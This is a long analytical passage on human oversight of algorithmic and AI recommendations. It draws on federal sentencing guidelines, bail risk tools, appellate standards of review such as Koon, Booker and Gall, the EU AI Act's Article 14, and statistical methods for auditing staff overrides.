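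If overriding an AI recommendation requires a form and a supervisor's signature, but staff can edit the inputs until the recommendation changes, some will do that instead. The institution will then record fewer overrides and know less about why staff disagree with the recommendations. Brayne and Christin's ethnographic study of a police department and a criminal court, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible places instead of removing it.

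### How a recommendation shares the blame

People also consider what will happen to them if a decision goes wrong. Albright models this with a bail judge who loses public standing when a defendant released on easy terms gets into trouble. Let p be the chance of trouble and c the blame that would follow. If the judge sets money bail, there is a chance d that the defendant stays in jail, at a cost k to the judge. Easy terms cost the judge less when p × c is smaller than d × k, or

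p < d × k / c.

Suppose d is 50 percent, k is 2 and c is 10. The judge will be lenient when the risk is below 10 percent. If an official recommendation of leniency means the legislature takes half the blame, c falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 20 percent. The judge now gives easy release terms to defendants with a 15 percent risk, despite having learned nothing about them from the recommendation.

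Kentucky allowed a test of this idea because judges could already see defendants' risk levels before the 2011 law added recommendations. If judges used the recommendations only as information, the law should have changed little. Instead, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

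That 50 percent increase overstates the effect of the recommendations, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail for borderline cases by the 30 to 40 percent mentioned earlier. Albright's March 2024 draft had put the effect of the recommendation alone at 50 percent. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors, even though judges could easily see without a tool that they were low risk.

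The results fit the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame, but other explanations are possible. Some judges may have respected the legislature's view of what bail is for. Others may have found it easier to agree because overriding required a reason, though saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. Even with protection from blame and a duty to give reasons, judges set money bail for roughly half of the defendants covered by the recommendation. The legislature had asked for a large change from judges' earlier habits. It recommended leniency for scores below 14, while a cutoff of 4 would have matched those habits.

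Overseers who depart from a recommendation toward leniency are more exposed to blame than if they had no tool at all. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail had been inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. An institution that wants good overrides therefore has to share the blame when they turn out badly. It could promise to defend any departure that rests on a permitted ground and a recorded reason, whatever happens afterward.

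Recommendations probably also affect people in ways other than through blame. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used errors in calculating the sentences recommended under sentencing guidelines. When an error made the recommendation too high or too low, the actual sentences moved in the same direction. Judges who had the right to depart did not fully correct the errors, perhaps because they did not know about them.

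### Legal duties to allow overrides

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in hiring, lending and the courts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes the two main provisions. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Penalizing staff for using the override would be hard to reconcile with Article 26.

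These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it does not require a person to make each decision. Someone who monitors many decisions and can step in may provide better oversight than someone who clicks through them all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company can try to satisfy that wording by having an employee approve every result, however hastily.

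Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies assume people can provide oversight that they cannot. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stressed that a person must have discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that an organization can escape restrictions on machine-only decisions by adding a token human. Giving people discretion does not ensure good oversight because they tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. "Meaningful" involvement has no agreed definition, and its usual elements either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

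Green is more concerned that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. In two American cases, state supreme courts approved the use of risk scores in sentencing partly because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If judges cannot recognize a bad score, that freedom protects nobody, and it lets the vendor and the agency blame whoever made the final decision. Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

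The bail evidence from the mid-Atlantic city supports Green, while the hotline and the Dane County trial show that some people can correct a tool's errors. Green acknowledges the hotline result but treats it as an exception. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. A law that lets people override a tool is based on the assumption that they will do it well, and Green wants the agency to demonstrate this first. Article 14 could meet that demand if regulators and courts read "effectively" to require providers to show results and not just supply a button.

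Later work mostly accepts the criticism and looks for conditions under which oversight might succeed. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) agrees that adding a person is not a complete solution, and points to training and to how much of the system's workings the overseer can see. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the Act anticipates over-reliance but cannot prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organizational design first and interface design second. It suggests matching the kind of oversight to the stakes, so that a person monitors routine decisions but personally decides cases that exceed a certain value or concern a vulnerable group.

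AI agents make the timing of oversight more important, because an agent may finish a series of actions before anyone can assess the first. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for planning part of the oversight in advance, while keeping the power to react. If effective oversight of an agent requires such planning, Article 14 would oblige the provider to design for it. A manager overseeing a purchasing agent, for example, might decide beforehand which suppliers it may use, how much it may spend and which orders need approval. The manager would then exercise most of their discretion before the agent recommends anything, without knowing the facts that might justify a departure.

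## How strictly reviewers should examine a departure

A limit on departures has little force unless somebody checks whether people respect it. Appeals courts do this in federal sentencing. Between 1996 and 2007, Congress and the Supreme Court repeatedly changed how much those courts must defer to the trial judge. One executive's three-month sentence was overturned on appeal in 2004 and again in 2006, then upheld in 2008.

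### How the standard of review changed

Before the sentencing guidelines, appeals judges upheld almost any sentence below the statutory maximum. Trial judges rarely explained their sentences, and appeals judges had no recommended range to compare them with. The 1984 Act required appeals courts to decide whether a departure was "unreasonable" but did not specify how much they should defer to the trial judge. *What Feeney Got Right* (Goldstein, 2004) describes the confusion that followed. In 1989 the First Circuit, which covers much of New England, decided for itself whether a case was unusual enough to justify a departure, and many other circuits copied it. Four years later it began deferring more to trial judges, reasoning that they may have a better "feel" for what is ordinary.

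The Supreme Court chose deferential review in *Koon v. United States* (1996). Stacey Koon and Laurence Powell were Los Angeles police officers convicted of violating Rodney King's rights by beating him. The guidelines recommended 70 to 87 months in prison. The trial judge gave them 30, partly because King's own misconduct had helped provoke the officers and partly because they had already faced a state prosecution. An appeals court considered the departures afresh and rejected them. The Supreme Court told appeals courts to review departures for abuse of discretion instead, by asking whether a reasonable judge could have found the case unusual enough to justify one. It reasoned that trial judges see far more guideline cases than appeals courts do, and that departures depend too much on the facts of each case to produce general rules.

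Congress reversed this in the PROTECT Act of 2003, after the Justice Department complained that departures were undermining consistency. Appeals courts still had to accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless these were clearly wrong, but they now had to review de novo, without deferring to the judge, whether those facts justified a departure under the guidelines. Several courts avoided choosing between the old and new standards by saying they would reach the same result under either.

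De novo review lasted less than two years. *Booker* struck it down in 2005, along with the provision that made the range binding, and left appeals courts to decide whether a sentence was "reasonable". Some of these courts required stronger reasons for sentences further from the range.

Two decisions in 2007 explained what reasonableness meant. In *Rita v. United States*, the Supreme Court allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, because the trial judge and the Sentencing Commission have both arrived at it. This reasoning is weaker than it looks because the judge starts from the range, so the two opinions are not independent. Only appeals courts may use the presumption. *An Outline of Selected Appellate Cases After Gall and Kimbrough* (Wood, 2008) describes a trial judge who wanted to go below the range but felt bound to presume it was right. The appeals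 court ordered a new sentencing.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gall v. United States* (2007) dealt with sentences outside the range recommended by federal sentencing guidelines. Brian Gall had delivered ecstasy pills for seven months as a college student, then quit on his own, graduated and started a business. Prosecutors charged him more than three years after he quit. The recommended range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years of probation. An appeals court called this a "100% downward variance" and reversed the sentence because it found the circumstances were not extraordinary.

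The Supreme Court reinstated the probation and held that appeals courts must review every sentence for abuse of discretion, whether it is inside the range, just outside it or far outside it. They may consider how far the judge departed from the range, and a large departure needs a stronger justification than a small one. But they may not demand extraordinary circumstances, presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable, or use the percentage of the departure to calculate how strong the justification must be.

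The Court gave two practical objections to a formula. First, percentages exaggerate departures from low ranges, and probation is a 100 percent departure whether the range is one month or 100 years. Second, no one can say how large a percentage reduction a good reason justifies. Gall's withdrawal from the conspiracy clearly mattered, but there is no method for determining whether it justified a reduction of 30 percent or 100 percent.

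### One sentence under each standard

Suppose the guideline range is 24 to 30 months and the judge imposes 12 because the defendant is the only caregiver for a disabled brother. When the guidelines were binding, family ties could justify a departure only if they were exceptional.

| Period | What the appeals judges ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *Koon*, 1996–2003 | Could a reasonable judge have found this family situation exceptional? | The sentence stands if the evidence gives some support |
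| PROTECT Act, 2003–05 | Do we find it exceptional? | It falls if the panel thinks many defendants' families suffer as much |
| Reasonableness on a sliding scale, 2005–07 | Is the reason strong enough for a sentence 50 percent below the range? | Uncertain |
| Since *Gall* | Could a reasonable judge think 12 months right, given all the statutory factors? | It stands if the judge calculated the range correctly and explained the choice |

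A 26-month sentence for the same defendant would have been safe from reversal throughout. Before *Booker*, appeals courts could not review a sentence within a correctly calculated range, and since *Rita* they may presume such a sentence reasonable.

Courts applied three of these standards to William Thurston's sentence. A jury convicted Thurston, an executive at a medical laboratory company, of conspiring to defraud Medicare, the public health insurance program, of more than $5 million. The guidelines called for 60 months, the statutory maximum. The trial judge imposed three months, citing Thurston's good works and the probation given to the company's president, who had accepted a plea bargain. In 2004 the First Circuit reviewed the departure de novo, rejected both reasons and ordered 60 months. The trial judge withdrew from the case rather than impose that sentence.

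After *Booker*, a second trial judge also chose a three-month sentence. In *United States v. Thurston* (2006), the First Circuit applied the sliding scale and found the judge's reasons too weak for a sentence 95 percent below the recommendation. After *Gall*, the court had to review the case a third time. In *United States v. Thurston* (2008), it still doubted that three months reflected the seriousness of the fraud, but it upheld the sentence because of the deference it now owed the trial judge.

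The second and third rulings make the better comparison because the change between them was in how much the appeals court had to defer. The sentence, the facts and the statutory factors were the same in 2006 and 2008, and Judge Howard wrote both opinions. Between 2004 and 2006, the law on permissible reasons had changed along with the standard of review.

Deferential review can still overturn a departure. Raymundo Guevara-Lopez was 19 when police found $60,980 hidden in his vehicle, and he admitted to 25 or 30 trips carrying cash for Mexican drug cartels. The guideline range was 24 to 30 months, and the prosecution asked for a sentence within it. The judge imposed the maximum of 60 months. Seventy defendants with the same main guideline, offense level and criminal history category had received 13 months on average. The judge also mistakenly believed that Guevara-Lopez had committed the crime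 while on bail. In *United States v. Guevara-Lopez* (2025), the Tenth Circuit held the sentence unreasonable and ordered a new one. The Fourth Circuit (2025) explains that appeals judges in such cases consider both the decision to go above the range and how far above it the judge went.

### Whether judges respond to stricter review

Judges departed less when review was strict. Bibas, Schanzenbach and Tiller (2009), in *Policing Politics at Sentencing*, report that departures below the range on the judge's own initiative made up 8.6 percent of sentences in the eight months before the PROTECT Act and 5.5 percent while it was in force. In the year after *Booker* they made up 12.5 percent. The standard of review can't explain all of these changes, because the PROTECT Act also narrowed the permitted grounds for some crimes and pushed prosecutors to appeal more, and *Booker* made the whole range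 advisory.

Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011), in *Do Standards of Review Matter?*, tested more specifically whether the prospect of reversal constrains judges. If it does, judges with different views should sentence more alike under strict review than under deferential review. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more lenient than those appointed by Republicans, and this difference grew significantly when review was deferential. Fischman and Schanzenbach conclude that the prospect of reversal meaningfully constrains trial judges.

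Strict review did not constrain all judges equally. Judges appointed before the sentencing guidelines existed departed more often and gave shorter sentences than later appointees, and the standard of review made no significant difference to that gap. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review works better on judges who respect the rules it enforces. Staff who did a job for years before an AI tool arrived may resemble these older judges, in which case stricter review would mainly change how their newer colleagues behave.

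Strict review of departures can also push people toward other decisions that get less scrutiny. Bibas and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which Democratic appointees made larger departures when most of the appeals judges above them were also Democratic appointees. The politics of the appeals court had no such effect on adjustments to the offense level. Appeals courts examined departures closely but mostly accepted the findings of fact behind adjustments. A judge who expected the appeals court to object to a departure could sometimes reach a similar sentence by finding, for example, that the defendant had played a smaller role in the crime.

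### Which sentences reach an appeals court

A standard of review affects only the decisions that somebody appeals. For fiscal year 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission sorted 2,787 appeals of original sentences by how each sentence compared with its guideline range. The table compares them with all sentences imposed that year. The comparison is rough because some of the appealed sentences were imposed in earlier years.

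| Sentence | Share of all sentences | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Within range | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| Below range, prosecution requested or agreed | 25.2% | 10.0% |
| Below range, prosecution did neither | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| Above range | 4.8% | 15.4% |

Upward variances alone were 4.4 percent of sentences but 13.6 percent of appeals, mainly because defendants bring nearly all the appeals. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Type and Disposition of Appeals Cases* counts 2,815 appeals of original sentences by defendants and 14 by the government, including about four in which the defendant also appealed. Even the appeals in the third row must come mostly from defendants who were sentenced below the range and still objected to something.

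The government won 11 of its 14 appeals outright and one in part. Judges granted 11,349 downward variances that year that the prosecution had not sponsored, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, so prosecutors appealed at most about one in 800 of them. An appeals court is therefore very unlikely to reverse a judge who is too lenient, whatever the standard of review.

Prosecutors probably appeal only when they expect to win, so the government's high success rate does not show that review is strict or that most lenient sentences would fail. In 2001, when *Koon* governed, prosecutors appealed 25 departures and won 19, almost the same proportion.

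Of the defendants' appeals, 228 (8 percent) ended in reversal and another 41 succeeded in part. Many of these reversals may not have involved a departure, since half of all appeals concern sentences within the range. The Commission's tables do not give the grounds for reversal, but the procedure after *Gall* makes a miscalculation easy to challenge. Appeals judges first check for procedural errors, such as a wrong range, a clearly mistaken fact or a missing explanation, and only then ask whether the sentence is reasonable. They decide legal questions about the calculation without deferring to the sentencing judge. Wood's outline lists many cases in which a court ordered a new sentencing because the range was wrong. In one, the judge had put the defendant in the wrong criminal history category. The sentence fell within both the wrong range and the correct one, but the appeals court still sent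 the case back because nothing showed that the judge would have chosen the same sentence using the correct range.

A reversal doesn't always change the outcome either. Thurston received a second three-month sentence after the first was reversed. Courts that apply the same standard also reverse at very different rates. In 2025, the Eighth Circuit reversed 3 percent of defendants' appeals and the First Circuit reversed 20 percent. Thirteen of the First Circuit's 15 reversals came from Puerto Rico, so the gap may reflect sentencing there more than the strictness of the appeals judges.

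Bibas and colleagues cite a study that found that defendants waived the right to appeal in nearly two-thirds of plea bargains. They worry that a prosecutor and a defense lawyer can agree on a sentence that ignores the guidelines, and that neither then has a reason to appeal it.

### Who is better placed to judge a departure

Goldstein defends the PROTECT Act's de novo review, though not its other limits on judges. At the time, the test for a departure was whether the Commission had adequately considered a fact. Goldstein argues that this was a question about what the guidelines mean, on which the trial judge had no special knowledge. Trial judges should find the facts, but a panel of three appeals judges, who see cases from many courtrooms, can better decide which facts justify a departure. The panel's written decisions would also build up principles for later cases, and the Act helped by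 requiring trial judges to give specific written reasons.

Bibas and colleagues argue for stricter appellate review on political grounds. The guidelines were a compromise over how harshly to punish, they say, and a judge who departs because of personal philosophy undoes it. Three appeals judges are less likely than one trial judge to hold extreme views, and a single dissenter can expose a colleague who bends the rules. Bibas and colleagues suggest that every panel include a judge whose politics differ from the trial judge's. They would also have appeals courts examine more closely large adjustments within the guidelines, which usually lengthen sentences and which judges can manipulate. They are most troubled by deferential review of policy disagreements, such as the one in *Kimbrough*, because they see no way for an appeals court to tell a reasonable disagreement from an unreasonable one.

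The Supreme Court reasoned in *Gall* that the trial judge saw the defendant and heard the witnesses, and so gained insights that a written record does not convey. Trial judges also have more practice at sentencing. Each sentenced 117 defendants a year on average, and Gall's judge had sentenced more than 990 in total. In *Koon*, the Court had already rejected the government's claim that only de novo review could prevent unwarranted disparities.

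Baron-Evans and Stith oppose a later proposal by the Commission to have appeals courts enforce the guidelines more strictly. They argue that Congress meant judges to explain their departures, appeals courts to uphold the reasonable ones, and the Commission to learn from both. Strict enforcement interrupts this process and protects rules that the Commission never had to justify because, unlike most agencies, it is legally exempt from explaining its rules. Goldstein agrees that the original guidelines came with little explanation but expects appeals judges to supply the missing principles, which is difficult when they must first guess why a rule exists.

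*Booker* has since weakened Goldstein's main argument. When the sentencing range was binding, the appeals court had to interpret the Commission's rules. Now that the range is advisory, the court asks whether a sentence serves the statute's purposes for the defendant, and the answer depends much more on what the trial judge saw.

The remaining disagreement is partly about quantities. Suppose noise makes a trial judge's sentences miss the right length by 6 months on average, in the squared-error sense used earlier. If three equally noisy appeals judges average their views, the error from noise falls to about 3.5 months. But none of the three attended the hearing, and averaging their views does not reduce the error this causes.

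| Error from missing the hearing | Panel's total error | Trial judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.0 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6.9 months | 6 months |

De novo review by the panel improves sentences as long as missing the hearing adds less than about 4.9 months of error. A single reviewer with the same noise never does better than the trial judge in this example. Most workplaces would use a single reviewer, usually a supervisor, so they have less to gain from de novo review than an appeals court.

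### Who appeals an override

Both the prosecution and the defense can appeal a criminal sentence, but a decision made with AI usually has at most one side that can appeal. A rejected loan applicant may complain, but an applicant who got a loan against the AI system's advice will not. If the bank reviews its employees' overrides only after complaints, it will examine the harsh ones and never the lenient ones. Federal appeals courts, similarly, rarely hear complaints that a sentence was too lenient.

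The organization can give someone the prosecutor's role. A bank's risk department could challenge approvals, and applicants could challenge rejections, provided they know what the AI recommended. If the manager who bought the AI system decides which overrides to challenge, that manager has a stake in the result, because every override is an implied criticism of the purchase. One remedy, suggested by the mixed panels that Bibas and colleagues propose, is to include a reviewer with no stake in the tool. Some decisions will have no natural challenger on either side, so the organization will have to select which of those to review.

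### Whether strict review teaches people never to override

Suppose reviewers look only at overrides, and an employee cares equally about correcting an error and creating one. Let p be the employee's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and r the chance that a reviewer reverses an override, whether or not it was right. Let c be the personal cost of a reversal, where 1 is as bad as creating one error. Overriding is worthwhile only if

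(1 − r)(2p − 1) > r × c, or p > 1/2 + r × c / (2(1 − r)).

The table assumes that the reviewer, who can't see the employee's private information, reverses 30 percent of overrides.

| Personal cost of a reversal | How sure the employee must be before overriding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | Never overrides |

If having an override reversed carries a penalty of 2, the employee follows a recommendation even when 90 percent sure it is wrong. Some extra caution may be useful, because people in experiments reject too much correct advice. But in this example, a penalty slightly higher than the employee can bear stops even the best-justified overrides, and the organization loses the benefit of what its staff know.

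Federal judges kept departing from the sentencing guidelines under the PROTECT Act, even though a sentence within the guideline range was less likely to be reversed. But a judge who is reversed mainly loses some pride and has to hold a second hearing, while a nurse or loan officer whose overrides count against a promotion has much more to lose.

The threshold returns to 50 percent if reviewers examine followed recommendations as often as overrides and are equally likely to reverse either, as long as they reverse fewer than half. Both choices then carry the same risk. Since *Booker*, appeals courts have moved toward equal scrutiny by reviewing sentences within the range too, but *Rita*'s presumption still favors those sentences. Courts have almost never found one unreasonable, and Bibas and colleagues report that the first such reversal came more than two and a half years after *Booker*. An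 organization that adopts a similar presumption for AI recommendations should expect its staff to treat agreement as the safe choice.

### Stakes, size and grounds

A reviewer could look harder at decisions with high stakes, at large departures, or at certain reasons for departing. High stakes justify more effort, but they do not make the reviewer better informed. If a physician overrides a recommendation to operate and the patient's life is at risk, a colleague reviewing the decision should examine the patient as well as read the file. High stakes are also a reason to review decisions that follow a recommendation, since following a wrong one can also kill the patient. Sentencing appeals already concentrate on high-stakes cases, though no rule requires it. The median sentence on appeal in 2025 was 120 months, compared with 18 months for all sentences, presumably because a defendant with a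 long sentence has more to gain.

The size of a departure is easy to measure for a prison term and harder for a yes-or-no decision, where reviewers can instead use the distance between the score and the threshold. If a hospital admits patients at a predicted risk of 50 percent, sending home a patient at 90 percent is a larger departure than sending home one at 52 percent. *Gall*'s rule works well here. The physician should explain the first decision more fully, but the reviewer should not presume it was a mistake, since a fact like Meehl's broken leg can justify a very large departure. A fixed formula would have the same fault as the percentages in *Gall*, because it would measure the departure but not the strength of the reason for it.

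The ground for an override is the best guide to how much a reviewer should defer, because it indicates who knows more.

| Reason for the override | Who can judge it better | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Something the person saw or heard | The person | Deferential, with a check that the fact is recorded and relevant |
| A wrong input or miscalculated score | Anyone with the records | De novo |
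| A threshold that is wrong for a whole class of cases | Whoever has data on many cases | De novo, with one answer for all staff |

Appeals courts already do something similar when they defer on facts but decide legal questions about the calculation for themselves. Bibas and colleagues identified a weakness of this approach in sentencing, where judges who met resistance over departures could rely on findings of fact instead. If the hospital defers to anything a physician claims to have seen, a physician who dislikes the threshold can report that the patient "looked well". Reviewers can ask for a specific observation, such as the patient walking without help, and notice when a physician reports it about every patient.

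To review the last two grounds de novo, the reviewer must also be able to examine the recommendation. Anyone can recalculate a PSA score from its nine facts. If a language model recommends detention after reading a case file and gives no reliable account of why, the reviewer can form a fresh opinion of the case but cannot tell whether the model overlooked something or weighed it differently. The reviewer must then guess, as the appeals judges had to guess what the Commission had considered, and has less reason to prefer the recommendation to the judgment of the person who saw the case.

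## Checking departures across many cases and correcting the recommendation

A reviewer can judge from a single override whether the reason for it was sensible, but many errors show up only across cases. Suppose a bail judge goes against a tool's advice and releases a defendant with a 30 percent risk of missing court, and the defendant misses court. That does not make the decision wrong, because three in ten such defendants will miss court even if the estimate is perfect. But if the judge releases 300 such defendants and 135 miss court, compared with only 90 in 300 similar defendants released by colleagues, the judge is probably choosing badly.

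Case-by-case review also leaves out most decisions. Appeals courts see only the sentences that somebody appeals, and a supervisor who checks overrides never sees the bad recommendations that staff followed. An audit avoids both problems by examining a representative sample of all decisions.

Audits depend on good records. Federal courts must send the U.S. Sentencing Commission the charges, any plea agreement, the presentence report, the judgment and the statement of reasons, according to the commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021). Together these documents link the facts of a case to the recommendation, the decision and the judge's explanation. A comparable log for an AI system would contain the inputs, the model version, the recommendation, the person's decision and reason, and what happened afterward.

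### How to audit a body of decisions

Auditors should sample followed recommendations as well as departures. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year and overrides its AI system in 400 of them. Auditors check all 400 overrides and a random 400 of the 9,600 followed recommendations. They find 80 wrong overrides and 20 recommendations that staff should not have followed. The error rate is four times as high for overrides, but 20 errors in the second sample imply about 480 across all 9,600 decisions. An audit of overrides alone would therefore miss about six errors in seven. The true number of wrongly followed recommendations could plausibly be anywhere from 280 to 690, but even 280 is far more than the 80 wrong overrides.

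The auditor should decide each case before learning what the AI recommended or what the staff member did. An auditor who knows that a file contains an override may look for reasons to condemn it, or may defer to a colleague. If staff write notes only when they override, the notes can reveal an override. Staff could instead record their observations in a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation, which would also give the auditor some of the information that only they had. Two auditors should read some of the same files. If they disagree with each other in 15 percent of cases, a 15 percent rate of disagreement with staff is weak evidence that staff made mistakes.

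Random assignment of cases keeps the people with the hardest cases from looking like the worst decision-makers. Courts sometimes assign cases almost at random without planning to. In New York City, judges who worked the same courtroom and shift on the same weekday in the same month received cases more or less by chance. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, checked this by testing whether lenient and strict judges were assigned similar defendants.

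Finally, auditors should compare each overseer's outcomes with those the AI would have produced at equal strictness, as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges. Suppose one loan officer approves 60 percent of applicants, and 3 percent of those borrowers default. Another approves 80 percent, and 5 percent default. Suppose also that the 60 percent of applicants whom the AI rated safest would have defaulted at a rate of 2 percent, and the safest 80 percent at a rate of 6 percent. Then the first officer did worse than the AI and the second did better, even though the first had the lower default rate.

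The bank cannot observe defaults among people it rejected, which is the selective labels problem again. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) tries to address this problem with a statistical model that treats both the recommendation of Virginia's pretrial risk tool and the judge's decision as imperfect signs of whether a defendant would reoffend or miss court. The model then estimates how often each is wrong. It estimates that when the tool recommended release, judges correctly released defendants only 54.7 percent of the time. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) provides free software for the method and applies it to cases from Prince William County between 2016 and 2019. An agency could use the method without random assignment, but the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

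### Testing for mistakes that no preference could explain

A comparison at equal strictness requires auditors to know what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. Otherwise, they may mistake a judge's deliberate leniency toward young defendants for inaccurate prediction. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that needs much weaker assumptions. The test checks whether any preferences of a specified kind, combined with any private information, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. If no such combination could, the judge is making *systematic prediction mistakes*.

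The test relies on a simple property of thresholds. A judge who dislikes both missed court dates and needless detention should release defendants below some level of risk and detain those above it. The level may differ between groups, such as younger and older defendants. Within one group, however, the people released should never miss court more often than the people detained would have. Rambachan divides each group into bands by predicted risk and checks that

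highest rate of missed court among those released, in any band ≤ highest possible rate among those detained, in every band.

Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants from the lowest-risk band, releases 70 and detains 30. Five of the 70 miss court. Lenient colleagues see 100 similar defendants and release 95, of whom six miss court. Even if all five they detained would have missed court too, the total would be 11. Chance assignment makes the two sets of defendants alike, so at most 11 of the strict judge's 100 would have missed court if all had been released. Five of those 11 were among the 70 released, so at most six of the 30 detained, or 20 percent, would have missed court.

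Now suppose the same judge releases 50 people from the highest-risk band and 20 of them, or 40 percent, miss court. These releases are justified only if the judge's threshold is at least 40 percent, and the detentions in the lowest band only if it is 20 percent or less, so no threshold justifies both. Private information does not explain the inconsistency, because a judge who could pick out the safer people in the high-risk band would have released people who missed court less often.

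Rambachan (2022), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the test cannot work without some limits on preferences. If every recorded fact could affect how much a judge minds detaining someone, some set of preferences would justify almost any pattern of decisions. The analysis assumes that only certain facts, such as race and age, affect preferences, while the rest affect only predictions. This assumption can fail, and Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances that make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make the judge more reluctant to order detention. A judge who knowingly accepted the extra risk for the sake of the defendant's children could then fail the test without making a prediction error.

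Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York City judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. Depending on which facts the researchers allowed to affect preferences, 48 to 56 percent of the judges failed. Correcting for false alarms from testing 25 people lowered the share to 20 to 32 percent, or five to eight judges. The published estimate is "at least 20%" because the test catches only mistakes that no permitted preference or private information could explain. A judge can be less accurate than an algorithm and still pass, so the estimate is compatible with the finding that 90 percent of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm.

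The judges who failed treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. Every judge passed when the researchers tested only the middle, partly because defendants there differ less in risk, which makes inconsistent decisions harder to detect.

The pattern suggests a limited use for automation. In Rambachan's 2022 simulations, an algorithm that replaced these judges only at very high and very low scores did at least as well as they had, and up to 20 percent better, on a cautious measure that combined missed court dates with detentions. An algorithm that replaced them in every case did up to 25 percent worse under some assumptions about how bad detention is. An institution could therefore restrict overrides of very high and very low scores and allow more freedom in between. But New York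 changed its bail law in 2019, so the results may not apply to its judges today.

### How many cases an audit needs

Few employers have 5,000 decisions from each person. The number an audit needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it has to detect. To compare two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For error rates of 20 and 15 percent, n is about 900.

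Suppose 20 people each make 20 overrides a month, for a total of 400. The table shows how long it would take to compare two people, or two halves of the team.

| Error rates to tell apart | Overrides needed in each group | Two people | Two halves of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 60 | 3 months | 9 days |
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 20% and 15% | 900 | almost 4 years | 4–5 months |
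| 20% and 18% | 6,000 | 25 years | 2½ years |

Comparing one overseer with the other 19 combined is faster, but telling a 20 percent error rate from a 15 percent one still takes more than two years. If a blind review takes 20 minutes, auditing two groups of 900 cases also takes 600 hours. An agency that cannot spare those hours will not find out which of the two error rates its overseers have. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, presents examples from a criminal justice task force on AI, including one about tools that classify people in state prisons, and lists "available oversight capacity" among the things that should affect how an agency assesses a tool.

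These numbers are a serious problem for schemes that give proven people more freedom. Each of the 20 people makes 240 overrides a year. If they all had the same true error rate of 17.5 percent, luck alone would typically give the best of them an observed rate of about 13 percent and the worst about 22. A manager who relaxed the rules for the best and tightened them for the worst would be responding to differences caused by chance.

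Individual records can still identify people who are far worse than their colleagues, since three months is enough to distinguish an error rate of 30 percent from one of 10 percent. For smaller differences, the manager can combine each person's record with the team's average. If real differences between people are about as large as the differences luck produces in a year, the best estimate is halfway between the person's measured rate and the team's average. If someone has a measured rate of 13 percent on a team that averages 17.5 percent, the manager should expect that person's future rate to be about 15 percent.

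Auditors can also pool overrides by reason, and judge the reasons instead of the people who make the overrides. If the team gives the same reason for 100 of its 400 monthly overrides, auditors will have 900 examples in nine months. They may find that overrides based on a recent job loss are usually right and those based on an out-of-state address are usually wrong. The organization can then permit the first reason and restrict the second for everyone.

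Test cases with known answers are faster still. Someone who decides five old cases a day alongside the real ones will complete 900 in about nine months. Everyone can decide the same cases, as the judges did in the Second Circuit's 1974 experiment, so nobody's score suffers from a run of difficult ones. A software company could also plant a harmful command that will never run and see whether a programmer refuses it. But old files omit what someone would learn by meeting a patient or defendant, so tests that use them cannot show how well people use that information. And if planted errors are much more common than real ones, people will be more alert during the test than in ordinary work.

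### Departures as evidence about the recommendation

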